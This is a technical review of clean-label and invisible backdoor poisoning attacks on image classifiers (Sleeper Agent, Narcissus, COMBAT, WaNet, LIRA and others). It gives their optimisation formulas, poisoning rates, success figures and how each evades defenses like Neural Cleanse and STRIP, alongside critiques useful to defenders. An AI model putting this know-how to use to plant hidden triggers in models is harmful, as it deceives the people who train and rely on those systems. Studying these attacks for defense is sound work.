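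Two problems make the results hard to interpret. Feng and colleagues give no ASR for victims trained without poison. A pattern that makes all images look alike might push many of them into one class even without poisoning, so we can't tell how much the five poisoned images add. On TinyImageNet, clean accuracy was also two to seven percentage points below the baseline in most of their tests. A handful of altered images could hardly cause such a drop, so the baseline networks may have been trained differently.

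### How a surrogate fails

When poison doesn't transfer, the ASR is low but the victim's clean accuracy stays normal, because the altered images are few and, in a clean-label attack, correctly labelled. The attacker may not find out that the attack failed until they present the trigger to the working system.

In Souri and colleagues' tests, a different architecture weakened the attack most, but a different training routine also weakened it. When the victim used mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, Sleeper Agent's ASR fell from 85.3% to 69.8%, and clean accuracy fell by one point. Adversarial training, which adds images altered to mislead the network, cut the ASR to 52.8% and clean accuracy to 88.6%. Training with differential privacy, which limits each image's influence and adds noise, cut the ASR to 13.1%, but clean accuracy fell to 70%.

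Training length seems to matter less. Souri and colleagues trained their surrogates for half as long as the victims, and He and colleagues for less than a third as long, and both attacks still worked, though neither test isolates the effect of length. In the black-box tests of Sleeper Agent, the victims used largely the same optimizer, batch size and augmentation as the surrogates. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's setup would have to guess these settings and the architecture, and might do worse than the table suggests.

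A low ASR can be due to the victim's architecture rather than the surrogate, since some architectures need more poison, as Tran and colleagues found for attacks that used no surrogate. To tell which is the cause, a researcher can run the same attack with a surrogate that matches the victim. The same precaution applies when testing a defense. If an attack reaches only 5% ASR without the defense, the defense will appear to have stopped an attack that had already failed.

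### Which of these threats is realistic

The need for computing power won't stop many attackers. Souri and colleagues made their CIFAR-10 poison on two consumer graphics cards. Keeping the architecture secret helps only somewhat, because an attacker can build an ensemble of common architectures, and an attack success rate of 42% to 70% is enough for someone who can try the trigger more than once.

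Data is the more serious obstacle. A defender who trains on a public dataset should assume that the attacker has it and can train a good surrogate. If the training data is private and outsiders contribute only part of it, most of the results above overstate the threat from clean-label attacks, because the surrogates in those experiments learned from the victim's own images. The data-free results for ShadowPrint are a reason not to rely on privacy alone, though they come from one set of experiments with the gaps already described.

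Whether a surrogate is worth training also depends on whether anyone checks the labels. If nobody does, an attacker has little reason to train one, since plain mislabelled poison already gives a high ASR. They might still use one to find a fainter trigger, choose borderline images, or decide how often to change the labels of triggered images. Careful label review rules out mislabelled poison and leaves attacks such as Sleeper Agent, whose results vary widely from one pair of classes to the next. Souri and colleagues warn that real datasets are noisy and unbalanced, and that methods developed on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet may behave differently on them.

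Against those attacks, a defender should check where the images in each class come from. The 500 altered images in Sleeper Agent's main experiment are 1% of the training set but 10% of the target class, so if one contributor supplied them all, that contributor would be easier to notice within the class than in the whole training set.

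## Clean-label poisoning

A clean-label attack passes label review because the attacker alters only correctly labeled images of the target class. Getting the network to learn the trigger is difficult because it can already recognize those images without the trigger.

In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019) put a small black-and-white pattern in the corner of correctly labeled CIFAR-10 images. Even with the pattern on 1,250 images, a quarter of the target class, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. When they used images from other classes and relabeled them as the target class, about 75 images were enough.

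The gap arises because training responds more strongly to images the network gets wrong. With the usual cross-entropy loss, each training image pushes up the logit of its label in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network already gives that label. This push strengthens the link between the label and every feature in the image, including the trigger. If there are two classes and the network favors "bird" by a logit margin of 4 on a correctly labeled bird, then $p = 1/(1+e^{-4}) \approx 0.982$ and $1-p$ is only 0.018. A dog with the trigger and the label "bird" starts from a margin of −4, so $1-p$ is 0.982 and the push is about 55 times as strong.

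An attacker can make up for a weak trigger by poisoning more images, but a user who checks accuracy class by class would then notice a drop in the target class. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) found in *Narcissus* that simple clean-label triggers reach an ASR above 90% when about 70% of the target class carries them. At that rate, accuracy on clean images of the target class drops from 94% to around 85%, while accuracy on every other class stays above 89%.

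### Making the image harder to recognize

Tsipras and colleagues' answer is to damage the natural features of the target-class images before adding the trigger. Their main method uses adversarial perturbations, which are small changes calculated to make a classifier fail. For an image $x$ with its correct label $y$, the attacker looks for

$$x_{adv} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L(x', y;\, \theta)$$

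where $L$ is the loss of a surrogate with weights $\theta$. The attacker then adds the trigger to $x_{adv}$ and keeps the label $y$. If the change moves the bird in the example above from a margin of 4 to a margin of −1, the push rises from 0.018 to 0.73.

The bound $\varepsilon$ keeps the bird recognizable to people. Tsipras and colleagues settled on an $\ell_2$ bound of 300, for pixel values from 0 to 255. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so a change of that size moves each value by about 5.4 levels if it is spread evenly.

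The other method uses a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which turns a list of numbers (a latent vector) into a realistic image. The attacker finds the latent vectors $z_1$ and $z_2$ that best reproduce a target-class image and an image of another class, and generates a mixture:

$$x = G\big((1-\tau)\,z_1 + \tau z_2\big)$$

With $\tau = 0.2$, the image is a fifth of the way to the wrong class and still looks like the right one. (The formula in the paper has the two weights the other way round, but the example images fit this version.)

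With 75 perturbed images (1.5% of the target class and 0.15% of the whole training set), the ASR exceeded 50% for half of the classes. The GAN method was less effective. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that its images are blurry and contain few features, so the network only has to learn a weak link to the trigger, which isn't enough to change the prediction when the trigger appears on a sharp photograph of a dog. In support of this, they found that adding a little random noise to the poisoned images raised the ASR, while adding a lot lowered it. During training, the loss on the perturbed images was low with the trigger and stayed high without it, so the network was relying on the trigger to classify them.

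These results come from training without data augmentation, the random crops and flips that most people use. Augmentation made the corner trigger almost useless, because crops cut it off and flips moved it. Tsipras and colleagues then put the pattern in all four corners, after which augmentation raised the ASR. They also made the trigger fainter by shifting pixels by 16 levels instead of painting them black and white. The fainter trigger needed more poison, about 300 images or 0.6% of the whole training set. The attacker can still use the full-strength pattern once the model is in use, and doing so raised the ASR to nearly 100% in every case where the faint trigger's ASR was above 20%.

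In the main tests, the attacker knows the victim's architecture and has data from the same distribution. Tsipras and colleagues also tried a surrogate model with a very different architecture, trained on CINIC-10, a dataset with the same ten classes. The attack was weaker but still much more effective than adding a trigger to unperturbed images. This is some evidence that the attack can work with independent data from the same domain.

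### Hiding the trigger in feature space

A person inspecting the poisoned bird images can still see a pattern in the corners if it is strong enough. The attack in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* keeps the trigger out of the training data. It targets victims who download a pretrained network and train only a new final layer on their own images.

Take a slot machine as the source class and an Australian terrier as the target class, one of the pairs in the experiments. The attacker starts with a terrier photograph $t$ and a photograph $\tilde{s}$ of a slot machine with the trigger patch on it, and looks for an image $z$ that solves

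$$\min_z \;\|f(z) - f(\tilde{s})\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z - t\|_\infty < \epsilon$$

Here $f$ gives the features that the pretrained network computes. The constraint keeps every pixel value less than $\epsilon$ from its value in the terrier photograph, where $\epsilon$ is 16 levels in most of the tests. The solution $z$ looks like a terrier to people, but its features resemble those of a slot machine with a patch. The final layer receives only the features, so when it trains on $z$ with the correct label "terrier", it learns to give that label to patched slot machines.

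One such image would work only for one photograph and one position of the patch, so the attacker optimizes many images together. In each round, they sample new slot-machine photographs and put the patch at a random position in each. They then pair each poisoned image with a patched photograph that is close to it in feature space, and change the poisoned image slightly to bring the two closer. After many rounds, the poisoned images cover the region of feature space where patched slot-machine photographs lie.

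The attacker needs the pretrained network and some images of both classes, but not the victim's training images. In the experiments, the images used to make the poison were separate from those used to train the victim. The ASR was 56.3% with 100 poisoned images added to 800 clean ones in each of two classes, and 78.6% with 400 poisoned images. Mislabeled images with a visible patch gave 57.6% and 77.7%, so hiding the trigger barely affected the ASR in this setting.

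Patch size had a large effect. A patch covering 1.8% of the image gave an ASR of 56.3%, while one twice as wide gave 88.2% and one half as wide gave 37.0%. With 20 classes and 400 poisoned images, the ASR was 69.3% when the trigger had to work on images from a single source class, but only 30.7% when it had to work on images from any class. This is probably because a few hundred terrier images cannot resemble patched images from all 19 other classes.

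The attack depends on the features staying fixed while the victim trains. In a version that matched features at an earlier layer, the ASR fell from 49.6% to 35.4% when the victim retrained the last three layers instead of only the last one. For the same reason, the attack has almost no effect on networks trained from scratch. Souri and colleagues designed Sleeper Agent for that case. Spectral Signatures found none of the poisoned images in most class pairs, but it found 55 of the 100 in one pair and 8 in another.

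### A trigger that points toward the target class

Zeng and colleagues argue that these attacks need so much poison because their triggers are arbitrary. A checkerboard has nothing to do with birds, so the network has to learn the connection from nothing. Narcissus instead looks for a pattern that already makes a bird look more like a bird to a surrogate:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \sum_{x \in D_t} L\big(f_{sur}(x+\delta),\, t\big)$$

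In Narcissus, the attacker adds the same pattern $\delta$ to every image in $D_t$, their sample of the target class $t$, and adjusts the pattern to lower the surrogate's loss. Tsipras and colleagues instead change each image to raise the loss. By the arithmetic above, a poisoned bird image in Narcissus should produce an even weaker push than an ordinary one. The attack can still work because the pattern resembles features that the network learns from all the other bird images.

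This also explains why the attacker needs so little data. The direction toward the middle of the bird class depends mostly on the birds and much less on the boundaries with other classes. The attacker trains the surrogate on outside images of a similar kind, then briefly on target-class images. For CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues used Tiny-ImageNet as the outside data and made sure the two shared no classes. Even without training on target-class images, the ASR was 85.9%.

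With that training included, 25 poisoned images, or 0.05% of the training set and 0.5% of the target class, gave an ASR of 97.4% on CIFAR-10. On PubFig, a set of celebrity faces, three images gave 99.9%. On Tiny-ImageNet, 50 images gave 85.8%. That is also 0.05% of the training set, but it is 10% of the target class because Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes of only 500 images each. The surrogate's architecture mattered little. Across nine combinations of surrogate and victim on CIFAR-10, the ASR was between 82% and 100%.

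A large part of the CIFAR-10 result comes from magnifying the trigger at test time. Zeng and colleagues limit the trigger to 16 levels in the training images but multiply it by three when they attack the finished model, on the grounds that people check incoming images less carefully. In *COMBAT*, Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) repeated the attack with 25 images and no magnification and got an ASR of 47.9%. Their victim network and target class differed slightly, so magnification may not explain the whole gap.

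Several defenses failed against Narcissus in Zeng and colleagues' tests. Neural Cleanse flagged no class, because it looks for a small patch and this trigger covers the whole image. Fine-pruning reduced the ASR only from 97.1% to 90.8%. Anti-Backdoor Learning set aside 500 images as suspicious, but none was poisoned. I-BAU, which repeatedly reconstructs a trigger and trains the network to ignore it, gave erratic results even after 100 rounds. It began to erase real features of the classes before removing the trigger, so clean accuracy fell.

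One simple defense did work, because the trigger contains a lot of fine-grained noise. A detector trained to spot such noise found every triggered image. Zeng and colleagues then restricted the pattern to low frequencies, which cut the detection rate to 59%. But this version took 400 poisoned images to reach an ASR of 90.3%, 16 times as many as before, and clean accuracy fell from 95.6% to 93.2%. The claim to evade all the tested defenses therefore applies to this version, not to the one that used 25 images.

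### Training the trigger and the surrogate in turn

Narcissus designs its trigger on a surrogate that has never seen poison, whereas the victim will train on poisoned data. COMBAT deals with this by training a trigger generator and a surrogate in alternation. The generator is a neural network $g_\phi$ that takes an image and produces a pattern for it. The image with its trigger is

$$G_\phi(x) = \big(x + \eta\, Q(g_\phi(x))\big) * k$$

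where $\eta$ limits the strength of the pattern, $Q$ removes its high frequencies, and $k$ blurs the result slightly. The filter and the blur are there to defeat the frequency detector.

The surrogate's step imitates the victim. The attacker takes a batch of training images, adds the current trigger to some images of the target class $c$, and updates the surrogate's weights $\theta$ to classify everything according to its correct label:

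$$\min_\theta \sum_{\text{clean}} L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \sum_{\text{poisoned}} L\big(f_\theta(G_\phi(x)), c\big)$$

In the generator's step, the attacker holds the surrogate fixed and updates $\phi$ on images from all classes:

$$\min_\phi \sum_x \Big[ L\big(f_\theta(G_\phi(x)), c\big) + \lambda_2 \|\eta\, Q(g_\phi(x))\|_2 + \lambda_d L\big(h(G_\phi(x)), y\big) \Big]$$

The first term is small when the surrogate assigns triggered images to the target class, and the second keeps the pattern faint. The third is small when another classifier, $h$, still recognizes a triggered dog as a dog. The attacker trained $h$ on clean data and does not change it.

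Huynh and colleagues added the third term because the generator otherwise produces adversarial perturbations that fool any network for this task, with or without a backdoor. Without the term, the ASR was 94.7% on a poisoned victim and 91.3% on an unpoisoned one, so the poison had almost no effect. With the term, the figures were 97.7% and 6.6%. Few attack papers report the ASR on an unpoisoned network. It matters for Narcissus in particular, since a pattern that makes every image look more like a bird might fool a clean network too. Zeng and colleagues list an ASR of 0.44% for a network trained on clean data, but they don't say which of the compared triggers they used.

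COMBAT's surrogate needs the victim's whole training set or a very similar one. The 97.7% is for CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training set poisoned. All 2,500 poisoned images come from the target class and make up half of it. Huynh and colleagues report that overall clean accuracy fell by only 0.19 percentage points. But the target class is a tenth of the test images, so its own accuracy could have fallen by 1.9 points, or more if other classes improved. With 25 poisoned images and a stronger pattern, the ASR was 72.3%.

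The triggers transferred well to three other architectures on CIFAR-10, with an ASR between 87.1% and 98.7%. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the ASR fell to 23.1% when the victim was a vision transformer, which works quite differently from the surrogate. Huynh and colleagues attribute this to the small training set, and the ASR against a vision transformer did reach 99.8% on a much larger set of faces.

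In the paper's tests, COMBAT got past Neural Cleanse, fine-pruning and STRIP. The filter and the blur reduced the frequency detector's detection rate from 100% to between 16% and 34%, depending on the dataset. The main experiments don't include Activation Clustering or Spectral Signatures, which would be informative tests because an attack that alters half of a class gives these defenses far more poisoned samples to find.

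### Comparing the attacks

The table gives each poisoning rate as a share of the whole training set, with the share of the target class in brackets. For the hidden-trigger attack, the shares include the poisoned images that the attacker added.

| Attack | Data the attacker needs | Poisoning rate | ASR | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label-Consistent, CIFAR-10 | Images of all classes, from the victim's set or a similar one | 0.15% (1.5%) | Above 50% for half the classes, with a visible trigger | Crops and flips defeat the one-corner trigger |
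| Hidden-trigger, two ImageNet classes | Source and target images and the victim's pretrained network | 5.9% (11.1%) | 56.3% | Almost no effect on networks trained from scratch |
| Narcissus, CIFAR-10 | Target-class images and related outside images | 0.05% (0.5%) | 97.4% with magnification, 47.9% in a later test without it | A frequency detector finds the trigger |
| Narcissus, low-frequency version | The same | 0.8% (8%) | 90.3% | Clean accuracy falls by 2.4 points |
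| COMBAT, CIFAR-10 | The whole training set | 5% (50%) | 97.7% | Alters half of the target class |
| COMBAT with few images | The same | 0.05% (0.5%) | 72.3% | Needs a stronger pattern |

The rows aren't a ranking, because the tasks differ. For example, the hidden-trigger figure comes from a two-class task in which the trigger only has to work on one class.

Two groups retested the older attacks under common conditions, though each was promoting an attack of its own. With 25 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, the Label-Consistent attack had an ASR of 3.2% in Zeng and colleagues' test and 0.8% in Huynh and colleagues'. These low rates agree with the original paper, which needed more images. With 2,500 images, Huynh and colleagues got 65.7%, which is harder to reconcile with the original result of nearly 100% from about 300 images and a full-strength trigger. They may have used the one-corner trigger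 with augmentation, a combination that Tsipras and colleagues had already found to fail.

In the same comparison, Sleeper Agent reached 60.9% with 2,500 images, which is lower than the figure its own paper reported with 500. Huynh and colleagues tested it on images from all classes, although it was designed for a single source class. The original figure is more relevant to an attacker who wants to disguise images from one class.

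### Physical objects as triggers

In all of these attacks, the attacker changes the pixels of the image to be misclassified, which someone walking past a camera can't do. Zeng and colleagues filmed a demonstration in which a phone displays the Narcissus pattern in front of a camera and the network predicts "bullfrog", but they don't report an ASR for it.

In *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) tested ordinary objects more thoroughly. They photographed ten volunteers with and without seven accessories, including sunglasses, a fake beard and a face mask. The attacker wants the classifier to mistake one person, the source, for another, the target, when the source wears a particular accessory. To do this, the attacker alters some photographs of the target, none of which show the accessory, by matching either features, as in the hidden-trigger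 attack, or gradients, as in Sleeper Agent. The attacker knows the victim's architecture and has the training set and photographs of the source wearing the accessory.

Dao and colleagues altered 5% of the target's photographs, or about 0.5% of the whole set. With sunglasses as the trigger and pixel changes of up to 16 levels, gradient matching had an ASR between 85.0% and 99.4% for five pairs of people. Feature matching worked for one pair (80.9%) but reached at most 18.2% for the others. When they halved the limit to 8 levels, the ASR of gradient matching ranged from 0% to 97.2%.

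Dao and colleagues also tried the simplest approach, adding photographs of the target wearing the sunglasses. The ASR was zero for four of the five pairs, as expected from the CIFAR-10 results. For the fifth pair it was 35.0%, and it was 26.2% even when they added no such photographs. The target in that pair wore eyeglasses in some of the clean photographs, so the network already associated glasses with that person. When they removed the photographs with eyeglasses, the ASR dropped sharply. An attacker could look for an existing association like this in a dataset and choose the trigger to fit it.

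The same method did poorly on animals. With a tennis ball next to a cat as the trigger, the ASR for five target animals was between 5.3% and 13.4% at the same poisoning rate, and at most 36.3% at twice that rate. Dao and colleagues think the method worked better on faces because sunglasses cover the eyes, which a face classifier relies on, while a tennis ball leaves the cat in full view. For faces, the best accessory depended on the pair. With the fainter changes and 10% of the target's photographs altered, a face mask gave an ASR of 93.7% for one pair and 58.5% for a second pair, for which a fake beard gave 97.8%.

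Real objects also set off the backdoor by accident. In one test, objects resembling the fake beard fooled the network in 50.8% of cases when the source wore them. The network also misclassified other people wearing the real trigger as the target in 12.5% of cases, or 13.9% when the trigger was sunglasses. An extra term in the attacker's loss reduced these last two rates to 3.9% and 2.5% but barely changed the rate for lookalike beards. A company whose staff wear sunglasses might therefore discover such a backdoor by chance.

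In Dao and colleagues' comparison of defenses, Spectral Signatures stopped the attack, removing 97.3% of the poisoned photographs and reducing the ASR from 99.7% to zero. Activation Clustering removed 62.2% and a third filter removed 73.0%, but the ASR stayed at 99.7% in both cases. The remaining photographs were evidently enough for the attack to work, so a filter that removes most of the poison may not lower the ASR at all. STRIP detected none of the triggered images at test time.

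### Recent defenses and the limits of label review

Narcissus is still difficult for defenses from 2025 and 2026. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) presents a defense that inspects a network's weights to identify the target class and then removes the backdoor. Its experiments replicated the attack on CIFAR-10 with the Narcissus trigger, and on CIFAR-100 and a set of traffic signs with new triggers made in the same way. Every method tested for identifying the target class failed against Narcissus, but the defense could remove the backdoor when the researchers supplied the target class. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025), a modified version of the MM-BD detector detected Narcissus more often than the original did.

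Another approach, proposed in *SAGE* (2026), is to clean training data by its similarity to a small set of images that someone has checked by hand. Tsipras and colleagues had used a rougher version of this idea to show how easily a reviewer can find mislabeled poison. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to sort a CIFAR-10 training set by loss. The set had 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned with the BadNets attack. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, many with obviously wrong labels, while a random sample of 300 would contain fewer than one on average.

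They then sorted training sets that contained 300 of their own poisoned images and found that none of the 20 poisoned images with the highest loss was clearly mislabeled. A reviewer who checks only whether the label fits the picture would have approved all 20. However, the judges had designed the attack themselves and had chosen the size of the changes so that the images would pass.

A reviewer who also looks for signs of tampering may do better. The full-strength corner pattern is easy to see on a photograph. Dao and colleagues say the noise in their stronger attack is also clearly visible, though they found a way to make it smoother and still get an ASR of 97.8% for one pair of people. The hidden-trigger attack and Sleeper Agent put no trigger in the training images, so the only signs of tampering a reviewer might notice are faint changes to the pixels.

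Those changes are much easier to find with the original images at hand. The attacker in COMBAT may release or sell an entire dataset. If the dataset is a copy of a public one, the buyer can compare it with the official version file by file and find every altered image, however faint the trigger. Photographs that exist nowhere else, such as pictures that users upload of themselves, can't be checked this way.

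## Faint triggers and triggers that change with each image

Clean-label attacks get past a reviewer who compares images with their labels, but the trigger can still reveal the attack. A person may see it, or a defense such as Neural Cleanse or STRIP may detect it, since both rely on the trigger being one pattern that works on every image. Attackers make the trigger very faint to hide it from people, and vary it from image to image to evade these defenses.

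A trigger can be faint without changing from image to image, and vice versa. A faint chessboard pattern is hard to see but is the same on every image, so a defender can search for it as an additive trigger. The input-aware attack uses a different trigger on every image, but people can see these triggers.

Making a trigger faint or changing it with each image makes the backdoor harder to install. Zhong, Qian and Zhang note in *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack* (2022) that a network hardly learns a trigger that changes the image too little. A trigger that varies gives the network no fixed pattern to memorize. Most published attacks of these kinds therefore assume the attacker controls the victim's training.

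### Warping the image

Most triggers add something to an image. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) instead warps the image slightly. People are bad at noticing small geometric distortions because nothing foreign appears in the picture, but a network can learn to recognize them.

The attacker first makes a warping field, which lists, for each pixel of the new image, where in the old image its value comes from. They draw random shifts $R$ at the points of a coarse grid and turn them into a field $M$:

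$$M = \phi\big(\uparrow(\psi(R) \times s)\big)$$

$\psi$ divides the shifts by their average size, so $s$ sets the strength of the warp. The arrow stands for smooth interpolation from the grid to the whole image, and $\phi$ clips any shift that would reach past the border. The attacker makes the field once and uses it for every image.

When the field points between two pixels, the new value is a weighted average of their values. For example, if it points a quarter of the way from a pixel with value 100 to a neighbour with value 140, the new value is 110. The same shift changes nothing in a patch of even sky. So although the field is the same for every image, the change in pixel values depends on the image and is largest around edges.

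Nguyen and Tran first trained a network in the usual way, on clean images and relabeled warped ones. The ASR was high, but the network had learned pixel-level traces of the warping instead of the warp itself. Neural Cleanse recovered a small pattern of scattered dots and flagged the model. To prevent this, they added a third kind of training example, which they call noise mode:

$$(x, y) \mapsto \begin{cases} (x,\; y) & \text{with probability } 1-\rho_a-\rho_n \\ (W(x, M),\; c(y)) & \text{with probability } \rho_a \\ (W(x, M+R'),\; y) & \text{with probability } \rho_n \end{cases}$$

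$W$ warps the image, $c(y)$ is the attacker's label, and $R'$ is a fresh random disturbance of the field. Images with the slightly wrong warps in the last line contain similar traces but keep their true labels, so the traces no longer predict the target class and the network has to learn the exact warp. With this change, Neural Cleanse recovered a pattern as large as it does for a clean network. On CIFAR-10, the network correctly classified 93.6% of test images with a wrong warp, compared with 94.2% of clean ones.

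The choice of field hardly affects the ASR. Eight networks trained with eight random fields had an average ASR of 99.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

Nguyen and Tran assume that the attacker has total control of training. In principle, someone who only supplies data could try the same attack, since the noise examples are altered images with correct labels. But the experiments warp a tenth of the images with the trigger and another fifth with warps that don't match the trigger. A data supplier would have to alter 30% of the training set, and a third of those images would be mislabeled.

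Nguyen and Tran also displayed 50 warped images on a screen and photographed them with a phone. The network assigned 96% of the photographs to the target class. The attacker still has to warp the image digitally first, so this is a weaker physical attack than wearing sunglasses.

### A trigger that works on only one image

A year earlier, Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, had tried to remove the common pattern altogether. A generator network $g$ takes a clean image and returns a trigger for it, and the attacker trains $g$ jointly with the classifier $f$. Each training image $x$ with true label $y$ falls at random into one of three cases, and the classification loss is

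$$L_{cla} = \begin{cases} L\big(f(B(x, g(x))),\, c\big) & \text{with probability } \rho_b \\ L\big(f(B(x, g(x'))),\, y\big) & \text{with probability } \rho_c \\ L\big(f(x),\, y\big) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$B$ puts a trigger on an image, $c$ is the target class, and $x'$ is another image drawn at random. The first case makes each trigger work on the image it was made for. The second, which Nguyen and Tran call cross-trigger mode, requires the classifier to give the correct answer when an image carries a trigger made for a different image. The third preserves accuracy on clean images.

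A separate term keeps the triggers different from one another:

$$L_{div} = \frac{\|x - x'\|}{\|g(x) - g(x')\|}$$

If two images are 10 units apart and their triggers are 5 units apart, this term is 2. If the triggers are only 0.1 apart, it is 100, so the term heavily penalizes the generator for producing nearly the same trigger twice.

Nguyen and Tran removed each part to test what it contributes. Without cross-trigger mode, clean accuracy and ASR were as good as before, but a trigger made for one image worked on almost any other. Neural Cleanse easily caught this version, with an anomaly index of 9.43 against a threshold of 2. The index measures how unusually small the smallest recovered patch is. Without the diversity term, the generator produced the same pattern for every image. The classifier then had to give both the target class and the true class for the same picture, and training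 got stuck at 10% accuracy, chance level for ten classes. With both parts removed, the result was an ordinary BadNets-style backdoor.

The first of these results is the most useful to a defender. To defeat Neural Cleanse, triggers must look different from one another, and each must also fail on images other than its own.

Even in the full attack, a trigger made for one image still caused some errors when placed on another. The network correctly classified 94.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 88.2% of images carrying triggers made for other images.

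Smoothing the incoming images didn't help the defender either. Heavy smoothing reduced accuracy on clean images to 35.2%, while the ASR stayed at 99.7%. Nguyen and Tran don't report how many smoothed clean images were also classified as the target class, so some of that 99.7% may be due to the smoothing.

The attack has two practical drawbacks. The triggers are visible, and Nguyen and Tran themselves call them "unnatural". The attacker also has to run the generator on each image before submitting it, which requires digital access to the image and rules out using a sticker as the trigger.

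### LIRA's two-level problem

LIRA aims for triggers that are both faint and different on each image. The attacker in Doan, Lao and colleagues, *LIRA*, adds a pattern from a generator to the image, $T_\xi(x) = x + g_\xi(x)$, and solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[\alpha L\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \beta L\big(f_\theta(T_{\xi^*(\theta)}(x_i)), \eta(y_i)\big)\Big]$$

$$\text{where}\quad \xi^*(\theta) = \arg\min_\xi \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_\theta(T_\xi(x_i)), \eta(y_i)\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \|g_\xi(x)\|_\infty \le \epsilon \text{ for all } x$$

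The second line finds the best faint trigger for a given classifier, where $\xi$ are the generator's weights and $\eta(y)$ is the attacker's label. The first line finds classifier weights $\theta$ that give clean images their correct labels and images with that trigger the attacker's label. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between these two goals. In LIRA, the attacker controls both levels of the problem, so the trigger and the classifier can adapt to each other. Sleeper Agent also involves a two-level problem, but there the victim trains the classifier.

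Doan and colleagues solve the problem approximately by alternating between updates to the classifier and the trigger generator. In the first stage, the attacker trains the classifier on clean images and on images with the current trigger, while improving a copy of the generator against the changing classifier. After each pass through the data, the copy replaces the original generator. This delay keeps training stable. If the trigger improved at every step, the loss on triggered images could fall to almost nothing early on and leave the classifier stuck with poor accuracy on clean images.

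In the second stage, the attacker freezes the generator and continues training only the classifier. A classifier for photographs can take hundreds of passes to reach full accuracy, far more than the first stage allows.

Because the attacker trains the classifier to respond to the trigger, the trigger can be very faint. In the experiments, $\epsilon$ is 0.005, or about 1.3 of 255 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Sleeper Agent's limit was 16 levels. People in Doan and colleagues' viewing test did no better than guessing. But an ordinary image file stores whole brightness levels, so saving a triggered image would round each change to one level or none. The paper's experiments don't test whether the attack survives this rounding.

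Two other tests would help in judging LIRA. Its training objective has no counterpart to cross-trigger mode, so nothing in it stops one image's trigger from working on another, and Doan and colleagues don't measure how often that happens. They also don't report the ASR of LIRA's triggers on a network without a backdoor. COMBAT's ablation showed that a generator trained to fool a classifier may produce patterns that also fool clean networks. If that explains part of LIRA's success, a defender inspecting the model would find less evidence of a backdoor.

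### Reducing the number of colours

Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, get a similar effect without a generator. Their trigger is a reduction in colour depth. An ordinary image uses 8 bits for each colour value, which gives 256 levels. The attacker rounds each value $x$ to the nearest level that $d$ bits can represent:

$$T(x) = \frac{\mathrm{round}\big(\tfrac{x}{255}(2^d-1)\big)}{2^d-1} \times 255$$

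With $d = 5$, a value of 100 rounds to 12/31 × 255, or about 98.7, and no value changes by more than about 4. Dithering then spreads each pixel's rounding error over its neighbours, which prevents visible bands in smooth areas. The same rule applies to every image, but the change it makes depends on the image's pixel values.

Such a small change is hard to learn with ordinary training, so the attacker uses contrastive learning, which compares images and pulls those with the same label together in feature space. As negative examples, the attacker includes images adversarially perturbed toward the target class. This discourages the network from treating other small disturbances as the trigger, much as noise mode does in WaNet. The attacker needs full control of training to do this.

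Reducing the palette is also a routine step in image processing, so a user who converts pictures to fewer colours might set off the backdoor by accident.

### How these attacks do against Neural Cleanse and STRIP

The four attacks used the same architecture on CIFAR-10, so their results are fairly comparable. In the all-to-all version, the attacker wants the classifier to label images from each class as the next class.

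| Attack | Clean accuracy | ASR, one target class | ASR, all-to-all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No backdoor | 94.9% | – | – |
| WaNet | 94.2% | 99.6% | 93.4% |
| Input-aware | 94.7% | 99.3% | 93.2% |
| LIRA | 94% | 100% | 94% |
| BppAttack | 94.5% | 99.9% | 94.3% |

The differences are too small to rank the attacks, and an attacker who controls training can keep training until the ASR is high. The all-to-all figures are lower because the network has to recognize an image's true class before it can predict the next one, so the ASR can't rise much above clean accuracy.

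Neural Cleanse flagged none of the WaNet, input-aware or LIRA models, on three or four datasets each. It relies on the assumption that a small patch can send most images to the target class, but WaNet and LIRA change the whole image, and the input-aware attack has no single pattern that works on most images. (Doan and colleagues state the Neural Cleanse rule backwards, as if an anomaly index below 2 indicated a backdoor.)

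STRIP assumes that a trigger keeps working when the defender blends the image with others. Blending breaks WaNet's warp, and in the input-aware attack it changes the image so that the trigger no longer matches it. Doan and colleagues give a similar explanation for LIRA, where the pattern for a blend of two images isn't the blend of their two patterns. For all three attacks, the entropy of the predictions was in about the same range as for clean inputs.

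Fine-pruning also failed against WaNet and the input-aware attack, never reducing the attack success rate much below clean accuracy. Wang, Zhai and Ma report that BppAttack gets past existing defenses too.

The attacks' inventors ran these tests, mostly against defenses built for patches, so the results are weak evidence about defenses built for other triggers. WaNet uses the same warping field for every image, so a defender could in principle search for a small field that sends many images to one class, as Neural Cleanse searches for a small patch. That approach is much less promising against the input-aware attack, because a trigger recovered from one image is of little use on another.

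### Sample-specific triggers by poisoning alone

An attacker can use a different trigger for each image without controlling training. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, do this by poisoning the training data. They borrow a method from steganography, the practice of hiding messages in pictures. The attacker trains an encoder network to hide a short string, such as the name of the target class, in an image while changing the image's appearance as little as possible. The attacker trains a decoder network with it to read the string back. The attacker then uses the encoder to alter some training images and changes their labels to the target class. A victim who trains on this data in the usual way gets a network that links the hidden string to that class.

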